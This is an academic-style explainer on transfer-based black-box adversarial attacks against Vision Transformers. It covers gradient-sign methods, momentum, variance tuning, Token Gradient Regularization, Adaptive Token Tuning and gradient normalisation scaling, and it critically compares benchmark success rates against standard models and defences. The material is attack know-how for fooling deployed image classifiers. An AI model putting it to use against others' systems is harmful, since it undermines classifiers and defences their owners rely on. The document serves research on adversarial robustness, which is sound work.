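# Transfer-based black-box adversarial attacks on Vision Transformers, and why perturbations made on surrogate models generalise

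## Surrogate models, Vision Transformers and the basic attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For images, the alteration, called the perturbation, is usually faint noise spread over the whole picture. A person can still recognise the dog in an altered photograph, but the classifier labels it as something else. To find effective noise, the attacker needs the model's gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel's value to increase the model's error. Computing them requires the model's weights, which the owner of a deployed classifier normally keeps private.

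Keeping a model's weights private gives only limited protection, because noise computed on one network often fools another with different weights, and sometimes one with a quite different design. An attacker can therefore compute the perturbation on a model they control (the surrogate) and send the altered image to the hidden model (the target). Transferability is the perturbation's ability to fool the target as well. Researchers developed most of the basic methods on convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition until about 2020. Vision Transformers (ViTs) process images differently, and noise from a convolutional surrogate fools them far less often than it fools other convolutional networks.

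### What the attacker knows

In the taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but may have query access, which lets them submit inputs and see the predictions. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, classify black-box attacks by what they require from the target. Score-based attacks use the target's numerical output for each class to search for a perturbation that shifts it. Decision-based attacks use only the final label. Both require the attacker to send the target many altered versions of the image. A transfer attack sends nothing to the target until the image is finished, so the operator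 has no series of unusual queries to detect or block. In a mixed approach, the attacker queries the target to train a surrogate that imitates it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, dismissed this approach as impractical for large datasets because of the number of queries.

The usual "black-box" experiments assume an attacker who knows slightly more than the name suggests. The surrogate and target are nearly always both classifiers for ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. NIST lists access to data with the same distribution as the training data among the gray-box assumptions. The published success rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows the target's task and has a surrogate for it, but doesn't know the target's weights or design.

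An untargeted attack succeeds if the target returns any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder: in the tests of Wang and colleagues, an attack that warps the image during optimisation makes a ViT misclassify 59.8% of images, but makes it return the chosen label for only 7.2%. Most work on transfer to ViTs is untargeted, and formally it starts from this problem:

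$$\max_{x'}\; \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the surrogate and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, which grows as the surrogate's prediction moves away from $y$. The constraint keeps the change to each pixel value within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, usually 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most of the difficulty in transfer attacks arises because the problem does not include the target model.

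### An image inside a Vision Transformer

The Transformer is a network design from language processing, where it handles a sentence as a sequence of vectors. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their model ViT-B/16 ("Base" size, patches of 16 by 16 pixels) cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix $E$ turns those numbers into a vector called the patch's token, which also has length 768 in the Base model.

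The model then adds a class token to the front of the sequence. This token does not correspond to any patch, and its starting value is learned. The model also adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each of the 197 tokens, because they would otherwise carry no information about where their patches were in the image. The sequence then passes through 12 blocks, each with a self-attention part and an MLP part.

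Self-attention moves information between tokens. Learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value from every token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one. The token's output is the average of all the values under those weights:

$$\mathrm{SA}(z)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

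where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is their length. ViT-Base runs 12 such operations ("heads") side by side, with $d=64$ in each. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that processes each token on its own, without reference to the others.

Around both parts there is a skip connection, which adds the part's input back to its output. With LN for layer normalisation, a rescaling of each token, and MSA for the multi-head attention, block number $\ell$ computes

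$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell .$$

After the last block, the classifier reads the class token alone and ignores the other 196.

An attacker with a ViT surrogate backpropagates the loss along this route. The gradient starts at the class token and spreads to the patch tokens through the attention weights. At every skip connection, it splits between the attention or MLP layer and the direct path around it. A token gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to one token inside the network. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as the basic feature units of a ViT. This is a natural choice for an attacker because the step from patch to token is linear, so the gradient for a patch's pixels is the gradient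 at its token multiplied by the transpose of $E$. Any change the blocks make to the token gradients therefore carries through to the perturbation.

A convolution slides a small filter over the image, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, and the same pattern produces the same response wherever it lies. These two properties are inductive biases, meaning assumptions about images that are built into the architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that only the MLP layers of a ViT have these properties, while attention connects every patch with every other from the first block. The position embeddings initially contain no information about the two-dimensional layout of the patches, so the model has to learn it during training. When trained only on ImageNet without strong regularisation, their ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets (convolutional networks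 with skip connections) of similar size, but they matched or beat the ResNets when trained on 14 to 300 million images. The difference in inductive bias is also one possible explanation for poor transfer between the two families.

Later designs changed one piece or another of the scheme, and five of the names come up constantly in the attack literature, four of them designs that depart from plain ViT:

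- DeiT keeps the ViT architecture and changes the training recipe, so that ImageNet alone is enough data.
- CaiT, from *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021), stacks more blocks and brings in the class token only in the late ones.
- PiT pools tokens between stages, which leaves fewer tokens with more channels each, much as a convolutional network shrinks its feature maps.
- Visformer moves from the transformer design towards a convolutional one and ends up as a mixture.
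- Swin computes attention within small windows of the image and shifts the windows from block to block. It has no explicit class token, as *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) notes, so an attack that relies on one doesn't apply to it directly.

Swin and Visformer therefore reintroduce some of the locality that ViT lacks. Because transformers vary in their inductive biases, an attack's success rate against one of these models is only limited evidence of how well it will work against the others.

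### Three versions of the gradient-sign attack

Nearly all the methods for ViTs build on a short series of attacks that predate them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the hypothesis that neural networks behave almost linearly around a given input. If so, adding a perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$, the sum over all pixel values of the change times the gradient. With every change limited to $\varepsilon$, the sum is largest when each value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

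$$x^{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes that are individually too small to see can add up to a large effect.

The linear approximation gets worse with distance, and 16 steps of the pixel scale is some distance. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes $T$ small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient before each one:

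$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)\big)\big\},\qquad x_0=x$$

The projection $\Pi$ enforces the budget by moving any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the nearest allowed value.

Dong and colleagues added momentum and obtained MI-FGSM, the standard base for later attacks. It keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients, starting from zero, and steps along the sign of the total:

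$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The method divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values because gradient size varies a lot between iterations, and a single large gradient would otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient to keep at each iteration. With $\mu=0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found the best black-box success near 1, where $g$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

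With $\varepsilon=16$, a pixel that starts at 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. Over ten iterations, the step size is $\alpha=1.6$. If the normalised gradient at this pixel is +3 in the first iteration, in some small unit, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both move the pixel to 121.6. Their images are still identical, so they get the same second gradient, which we take to be −1. I-FGSM follows its negative sign and returns the pixel to 120.0. MI-FGSM with $\mu=1$ adds the two gradients to get +2, so it moves the pixel up again to 123.2. FGSM would move the pixel to 136 in its single step.

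The projection changed nothing here, and with these settings it never does, because ten steps of 1.6 add up to exactly 16. Dong and colleagues leave it out of their algorithm for that reason. The projection does matter in PGD (projected gradient descent), which is closely related to I-FGSM but starts from a random point within the budget, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains. If the random start put the pixel at 134, two upward steps would take it to 137.2, and the projection would return it to 136.

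### How Wang and colleagues measure success

Papers on transfer attacks use different images, surrogates and baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 reruns more than a hundred attacks under one protocol. It uses 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible dataset, resized to 224 by 224. The perturbation budget is 16 and the step size is 1.6. Untargeted attacks run for ten iterations and targeted attacks for 300. Attacks that change something other than the update rule use MI-FGSM as their base. The default surrogate is ResNet-50.

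They test each set of perturbed images on eight models with standard training. Four are convolutional (ResNet-50 itself, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), and the other four are the transformer targets ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tests the same four transformer families, using ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T.

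Wang and colleagues also include five defences. Adversarial training (AT) mixes adversarial examples into the training data. HGD runs a denoiser before the classifier. Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. NRP and DiffPure try to remove the adversarial perturbation before classification, NRP with a purifying network and DiffPure with a diffusion model.

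The measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of perturbed images that the model misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\big)$$

where $A$ is the set of perturbed images, $f$ is now the model under test, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The formula counts every wrong label, including any that the model would have given the clean image.

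*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses a different denominator. Its "fooling rate" is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. This hardly changes the result for I-FGSM, because nearly all its images fool the surrogate, but it can change the result for FGSM a lot. In the benchmark, FGSM fools the ResNet-50 surrogate on 49.2% of images and ViT on 11.9%. If every image that fooled ViT had also fooled ResNet-50, the fooling rate would be 24%.

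The benchmark's "Average" column overstates transfer because its thirteen results include the one on the surrogate itself. For I-FGSM, the average is 27.7%, but it drops to 21.7% without the surrogate, ResNet-50. The distortion is worse for attacks on several surrogates at once, because all four convolutional models are then surrogates. The black-box columns are the ones to quote, and these exclude the ViT column when the surrogate is a ViT.

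### Overfitting to the surrogate

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the three basic attacks have these success rates (in %) on the standard models:

| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
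| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time but ViT only 7.5% of the time. Adding momentum roughly doubles the rate for ViT, but only to 14.5%. Perhaps more oddly, going from FGSM's one step to I-FGSM's ten makes the attack twice as effective on ResNet-50 but less effective on every other model in the table.

This is usually called overfitting, by analogy with a model that learns the quirks of its training set and does badly on new data. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) compare the perturbed image to the trained parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the targets to the test data. On this analogy, it would be surprising if I-FGSM transferred well, because the attacker is fitting 150,528 adjustable numbers to a training set of size one.

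A model that is overfitting gets better on its training data while it gets worse on test data, and Dong and colleagues found this pattern in I-FGSM. They crafted images on Inception-v3 and raised the number of iterations from one to ten. Success on the surrogate was soon complete, but success on other networks gradually fell. This decline is better evidence of overfitting than low success on a target alone, since the target might be hard to fool. With MI-FGSM, success on the other networks stayed high.

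Transformers are not inherently hard to fool. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) reports that images crafted on a ViT with I-FGSM fool that ViT 99.7% of the time, but fool PiT, another transformer, only 20.0% of the time. MI-FGSM raises the rate for PiT to 44.6% and for Swin from 33.1% to 60.6%. The gap between surrogate and target therefore also exists among transformers, so a mismatch between convolution and attention can't fully explain it.

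Dong and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where the predicted label changes. Adversarial examples can transfer because different networks learn similar boundaries around a given image. But each network also has its own small pockets of error, and an attack that follows only the latest gradient easily ends up in one. Momentum should carry the image past such pockets. To support this explanation, they measured the angle between successive updates and found that the direction is steadier with momentum.

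They also mention that momentum may help simply by making the noise larger. Steadier directions produce larger perturbations within the same budget because fewer pixels reverse direction, as the pixel above did under I-FGSM, and larger perturbations might transfer better. The table gives some reason to doubt that size is the whole explanation. FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full 16, so its noise is about as large as the budget permits, yet MI-FGSM does better on all seven black-box models. Size may still account for part of momentum's advantage over I-FGSM, but the success rates alone don't show how much.

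The analogy with training also has a weakness. In ordinary machine learning, good results on training data can be expected to carry over to test data because both come from the same distribution, but ResNet-50 and ViT were not drawn from a common distribution of models. The analogy has still been useful for designing new attacks. Lin and colleagues used it to derive two ways to improve transfer, matching the two standard ways to make a trained model generalise. One is a better optimiser, for example one that uses momentum. The other is more training data, which here means more surrogates, or altered copies of the image that substitute for them.

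## Reducing the variance of gradients

Momentum steadies an attack by summing the gradients of successive iterations, so it only uses points that the image has already passed through. An attacker with full access to the surrogate can also compute gradients at neighbouring images, or alter the gradient as it propagates back through the network. The methods below are based on roughly the same premise, that the gradient varies too much and a perturbation that follows these variations overfits to the surrogate.

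These methods don't all reduce the same kind of variance. Variance tuning reduces the variance among gradients at nearby inputs, while Token Gradient Regularization reduces the variance among the gradients of different tokens inside one network. Some attacks on several surrogates reduce the variance across models, which a later section covers. Reducing one kind of variance doesn't guarantee a reduction in another.

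### Variance across nearby inputs

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, correct each gradient with information from the image's surroundings. For an image $x$ they draw $N$ random offsets $r_i$, in which every pixel value is uniform between $-\beta\varepsilon$ and $+\beta\varepsilon$, and compute

$$V(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x+r_i),y)-\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x),y).$$

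They call $V$ the gradient variance, but it isn't a variance in the statistical sense. It is a vector with one signed number per pixel value: the average gradient in the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the centre. Their attack, VMI-FGSM, adds this vector to the gradient before the momentum step of MI-FGSM:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)+V(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)+V(x_{t-1})\|_1}$$

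The subscript $t-1$ is easy to miss. In the original algorithm the correction comes from the previous iterate, and it is zero at the first step, where VMI-FGSM and MI-FGSM are therefore identical. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 benchmark, write the formula with $V(x_t)$ instead. With that version the gradient at $x_t$ cancels, and what remains is the average gradient around the current image:

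$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)+V(x_t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t+r_i),y)$$

The original version doesn't simplify this way. It equals the average gradient around the previous image plus the change in the raw gradient since then. Stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), one of the training methods that Wang and He cite as an inspiration, has the same form.

The two versions can behave quite differently. Suppose that at one pixel the average gradient around the previous image was +0.5, but the gradient at the image itself was +3.0, so that $V=-2.5$. If the new gradient is +2.8, the corrected value is +0.3, which is close to the average, so the correction has removed a spike. But if the new gradient is −1.0, the corrected value is −3.5, which is further from the average than the raw gradient. The original correction therefore helps when the gradient deviates from its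 surroundings in the same way for two steps in a row, but can make it worse otherwise. Several later attacks avoid this problem by averaging around the current image, and their designers usually attribute the benefit to the flatness of the loss, which has its own section below.

Wang and He use $N=20$ samples and set $\beta=1.5$, so pixel values in the samples can differ from those in the image by up to 24. This exceeds the perturbation budget of 16, and the image itself changes by only 1.6 per iteration. The attack needs 21 gradients per iteration, compared with one for MI-FGSM. In their ablations, $\beta=0.2$ already improved transfer a lot. Success on normally trained targets peaked at $\beta=1.5$, but success on adversarially trained targets was still rising at that value. Using more than 20 samples helped little.

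With the convolutional network Inception-v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the attack success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on the related Inception-v4, and from 13.1% to 32.8% on an adversarially trained Inception-v3. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the rate from 14.5% to 31.9% on ViT and from 28.1% to 53.5% on Swin. The method therefore about doubles the success rate on transformers, although it uses nothing specific to them.

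Wang and He's explanation is less convincing than their results. They treat the attack as stochastic gradient descent, in which gradients vary because each step uses a random part of the training data. An attack on one fixed surrogate has no such randomness, since the same image always produces the same gradient. Their method instead makes each update depend less on the image's exact pixel values. This could well matter for transfer, but the analogy with stochastic gradient descent doesn't show why.

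### Token Gradient Regularization, step by step

Zhang and colleagues object that variance tuning only smooths the gradient at the input. Inside a ViT, the gradients of different tokens can still differ wildly, and they suspect that the extreme ones reflect features particular to the surrogate. Their method, Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), leaves the forward pass alone and edits the gradient during backpropagation, block by block, at three places:

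1. At the attention map, TGR first multiplies the gradient by 0.25. It then looks at each head separately and finds the most extreme entries. An entry belongs to a pair of tokens, so TGR sets the whole row and the whole column of that entry to zero.
2. At the QKV component, the layer that computes queries, keys and values, TGR multiplies the gradient by 0.75. In each channel it ranks the tokens by their gradient and sets the extreme entries to zero.
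3. At the MLP, TGR does the same as at the QKV component, but with a factor of 0.25.

The parameter $k$ sets how many extreme values to remove at each end of the ranking, and its default is $k=1$. Zhang and colleagues describe these values as the top and bottom "gradient magnitude", which probably means the most positive and most negative values. The phrase could also suggest the values nearest zero, but removing those would hardly change the variance.

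With $k=1$, TGR deletes only a small share of the gradient entries. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so TGR removes two of 197 entries in each QKV or MLP channel, about 1%. In each head of the attention map, the two rows and two columns it removes cover at most 784 of 38,809 entries, or 2%. But the scaling affects the whole gradient passing through the component.

If six token gradients in one channel are 0.2, −0.1, 3.0, −2.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their variance is about 2.54. Setting 3.0 and −2.5 to zero reduces it to 0.018. Multiplying all six by 0.25 instead reduces it to 0.16. Doing both reduces it to 0.0011.

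Zhang and colleagues measured this variance across tokens in ViT-B/16, using 100 images. They split the network into shallow, middle and deep blocks:

| Blocks | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | TGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 7.5 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Middle | 37.6 | 19.1 | 5.1 |
| Shallow | 70.9 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| Average | 38.7 | 19.1 | 4.4 |

Backpropagation runs from the deep blocks to the shallow ones, which is the order of the rows. Under MI-FGSM, the variance of the gradient grows more than ninefold along the way. VMI-FGSM halves the variance, but it still grows by nearly the same factor. Under TGR, the variance grows about fourfold.

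### Whether lower variance explains the gains

TGR also transfers better. The next table lists the average token variance and the success rates (in %) that Zhang and colleagues report for a ViT-B/16 surrogate. The success rates are averaged over each group of targets, excluding the surrogate.

| Attack | Token variance | Seven other transformers | Four standard CNNs | Three adversarially trained CNNs |
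|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.7 | 49.9 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 19.1 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 29.0 |
| TGR | 4.4 | 69.8 | 42.7 | 29.3 |

Success rises in every column as the variance falls, which is consistent with their account, but the gains aren't proportional to the reductions in variance. Going from MI-FGSM to VMI-FGSM halves the variance and adds 12 points on standard CNNs. Going from VMI-FGSM to TGR cuts the variance by another factor of four but adds only 1.4 points on standard CNNs and 0.3 on the adversarially trained networks. TGR's gain over VMI-FGSM on CNNs depends heavily on the surrogate. It is also small with CaiT, but with PiT the average rises from 44.2% to 68.0%. TGR also needs only one gradient per iteration, while VMI-FGSM needs 21.

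Part of the fall in variance also follows arithmetically from scaling the gradients. Multiplying a set of gradients by $s$ multiplies their variance by $s^2$, so a factor of 0.25 divides the variance by 16, whatever the gradients are. TGR reduced the measured variance by a factor of about nine in total. Scaling could produce a fall of that size even if the deletions contributed nothing.

Such a fall in variance may also have no effect on the attack. MI-FGSM divides the input gradient by its size and then takes the sign of the running total. If TGR multiplied the whole gradient by 0.25, the variance would fall by a factor of 16, but the final image would be the same.

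In a ViT, however, the scaling isn't uniform, because of the skip connections. If a block computes $z+B(z)$, where $B$ is the attention or MLP branch with Jacobian $J$, then scaling the gradient in the branch by $s$ changes the gradient that leaves the block from $(I+J^\top)g$ to

$$(I+sJ^\top)\,g .$$

The direct path keeps its full weight. Over many blocks, a route through $m$ branches, each scaled by $s$, keeps $s^m$ of its weight, so a route through three MLPs with $s = 0.25$ keeps 1/64. In the attention branch, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention map is multiplied by both 0.25 and 0.75 and keeps about 19%, while the part that reaches the values without passing through the map keeps 75%. TGR therefore shifts weight towards the skip connections and away from the attention map. The skip-gradient and attention-skipping attacks in the next section do this deliberately,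 and they can be described without the idea of variance.

Setting $k=0$ best separates scaling from deletion in these experiments, because TGR then scales the gradients but removes no tokens. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues found that transfer rose from $k=0$ to $k=1$, so deletion adds something to scaling. But transfer dropped after $k=3$. This is hard to reconcile with the variance account, because removing more of the extremes should make the remaining gradients even more uniform. Zhang and colleagues explain the drop by saying that too many deletions distort the original gradient. That's plausible, but it means that low variance can't be the only thing that matters.

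They also switched the three components on and off:

| Components with TGR | ViTs | CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 29.0 | 19.5 |
| MLP only | 57.3 | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| QKV only | 64.1 | 33.7 | 23.1 |
| Attention only | 67.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| All three | 73.6 | 42.7 | 29.3 |

Excluding the surrogate, on which the attack succeeds 100% of the time, the average success rate on ViTs rises from 49.9% with none of the three components to 69.8% with all three. Attention contributes the most and the MLP alone contributes almost nothing, although TGR scales the gradients of both by 0.25, which by itself cuts their variance by the same proportion. The MLP helps more in combination, where adding it to the other two raises the ViT average, with the surrogate included, from 69.7% to 73.6%. That the effect depends so much on where the variance is reduced suggests that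 lower variance alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the importance of attention to its large influence on the output, but the attention gradient may also be responsible for much of the overfitting. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, dropped attention blocks at random while crafting the perturbation. Dropping a few raised average success on 13 targets, but dropping too many could lower it. Zhang and colleagues' tables hint at the same explanation. An attack that discards the attention gradient reaches 62.8% on the seven other transformers, and TGR applied to attention alone reaches about 62.7% once the surrogate is excluded from the average, so evening out the gradient of the attention map apparently works no better than discarding it.

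TGR also works on a convolutional surrogate, where it edits the gradients of the feature maps. With ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues got these success rates (in %):

| Target | VMI-FGSM | TGR |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 66.3 | 75.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 33.4 | 29.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 21.5 | 17.2 |

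TGR leads by about nine points on the standard networks but trails by about four on the adversarially trained ones. This fits the earlier finding that attack success on adversarially trained targets kept rising as the neighbourhood widened, after success on standard targets had peaked. Smoothing gradients across inputs seems to help against adversarially trained targets in a way that editing gradients inside the network doesn't.

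### Adaptive Token Tuning

Setting a gradient to zero discards whatever information it carried. Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, argue that the largest token gradients may well belong to important features of the image, so that an attack which deletes them overlooks part of what it should be disrupting. Their method, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT, 2024), shrinks these gradients instead. In block $\ell$ it multiplies the largest one by

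$$\gamma+\lambda\left(1-\sqrt{\Phi_\ell/\Phi_{\ell+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi_\ell$ is the variance of the token gradients in that block and $\Phi_{\ell+1}$ the variance in the next deeper one, which backpropagation has already passed. At the attention map, the method applies the factor to the row and column of the largest entry. If the variance grows from one block to the next, the square root exceeds one and the factor gets smaller, which should keep the growth in check.

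With the chosen values, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.01$, ATT roughly halves the largest token gradients, and the adaptive part changes this very little. If the variance quadruples between two blocks, the factor is 0.49 instead of 0.50, and a hundredfold increase lowers it only to 0.41.

Ming and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance. For $n$ token gradients with mean $\bar g$ and largest value $g_j$, multiplying $g_j$ by $\gamma$ reduces the variance by

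$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g_j}{n}\Big[(g_j-\bar g)+(\gamma g_j-\bar g')\Big],$$

where $\bar g'$ is the mean after the change. The reduction is positive as long as $g_j$ is far enough above the mean. In the example with six tokens, halving 3.0 reduces the variance from 2.54 to 1.43. The theorem doesn't mention a target model, however, so it has no bearing on transfer. Ming and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the link between variance and transferability lacks theoretical support.

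Their own experiments are also evidence against a simple link. Raising $\lambda$ made the variance smoother across the blocks but didn't always raise the success rate, so they chose a small value.

One ablation of ATT suggests that the extreme tokens themselves matter. It switched off every other part of the method, including the scaling of whole components, and only shrank the extreme token gradients by the fixed factor. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, this version fooled the four standard CNNs 46.2% of the time, compared with 42.7% for TGR and 29.0% for MI-FGSM. Rerouting through the skip connections can't explain this gain, because the edit affects so few entries. The milder edit also beat TGR's deletions, so again the larger cut in variance didn't bring better transfer. The adaptive factor raised the figure slightly, to 47.5%.

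This is worth replicating, because other ablations in the same paper contain an error. One table varies which components ATT acts on, and another varies which of its strategies are active, yet their numbers for ViT-B/16 are identical in all eight rows. At least one table must be wrong, and neither can help establish what each part contributes.

The full ATT attack has two other parts that have little to do with variance. It removes the attention gradient entirely in the deep blocks of most surrogates, and it can drop patches of the perturbation during optimisation, a kind of image transformation. Ming and colleagues report that ATT without patch dropping scores 77.4% on the seven other transformers when ViT-B/16 is the surrogate, compared with 69.8% for TGR.

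### Gradient normalisation scaling

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling*, reach almost the opposite diagnosis. They blame the mild gradients and want to keep the large ones, which they argue give the attack its strength.

Their method, GNS, works on the gradients of the query, key and value matrices, divided into channels. For each channel it computes the mean absolute gradient. It then takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these numbers across all channels, and counts a channel as mild if its own value lies below $\mu+u\sigma$, with $u=1$ by default. This covers most channels. Within a mild channel, GNS changes each gradient $g$ to

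$$g\cdot\tanh\left(\left|\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}\right|\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent is near zero for small arguments and near one for large ones, so the formula shrinks values close to $\mu$ and leaves values far from it almost unchanged. As printed, the formula oddly compares a signed gradient with an average of absolute values. With $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, for example, it reduces a gradient of +1 to zero but barely changes a gradient of −1.

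To test the diagnosis, Zhu and colleagues compared removing the mild gradients with removing the extreme ones. Removing the mild ones led to higher attack success for every threshold $u$ between −1 and 1. Although TGR targets extreme gradients, it could still help alongside GNS because the two methods rank different things. TGR removes individual tokens that stand out within a channel, while GNS weakens whole channels in which the gradients are generally small.

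They argue that mild gradients do harm because small gradients lead to small update steps, which encourage overfitting. This reason is weak. Their attack, like the others here, updates the image with the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, however small that gradient is.

GNS is nonetheless a useful test of the variance account, because small values contribute little to variance. If we set the four small values in the six-token example to zero and keep 3.0 and −2.5, the variance only falls from 2.54 to 2.53. On the variance account, such an edit should have almost no effect. Yet in the ablation by Zhu and colleagues, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, GNS alone raised average success on 14 black-box targets from 38.1% to 59.8%. Their own run of TGR averaged 60.0% on the same targets. The comparison isn't exact, since GNS acts on channels and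 the example concerns tokens, and measuring the token variance under GNS would make it much stronger. So far, low variance looks more like a by-product of some useful edits than the reason they work.

Zhu and colleagues report a lead of about 15 points over TGR for GNS combined with a second step, which averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image with altered frequencies. The combination averages 71.3% on the 14 targets. In the same ablation, GNS without the second step is level with TGR, although Ren and colleagues describe GNS as an improvement on TGR.

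### The revisions under one protocol

The benchmark of Wang and colleagues includes TGR and ATT with a ViT surrogate, but not GNS. It also includes the method of Ren and colleagues, Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR), which changes the forward pass and belongs to the next section. These are the average success rates (in %) without the ViT column:

| Attack | PiT, Visformer and Swin | Four CNNs | Five defences |
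|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 68.5 | 68.9 | 44.3 |
| ATT | 75.0 | 70.1 | 45.0 |
| FPR | 64.2 | 73.1 | 44.5 |

In the benchmark, ATT keeps its advantage over TGR on other transformers, at more than six points, but its advantage on CNNs and defences falls to about one point. Ming and colleagues reported a seven-point advantage on standard and adversarially trained CNNs together and concluded that ATT transfers especially well between architectures, but the benchmark results don't support that conclusion.

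The choice of baseline probably accounts for some of the difference. The TGR results reported by Ming and colleagues match the original paper's to the decimal. When Zhu and colleagues reran TGR, also from ViT-B/16 and with the same budget, it did considerably better, reaching 55.4%, 50.6% and 45.2% on three standard Inception networks, compared with 47.5%, 42.3% and 37.6% in the original paper. ATT's published figures for these three targets are 53.3%, 49.0% and 45.4%, which are no better overall than the rerun.

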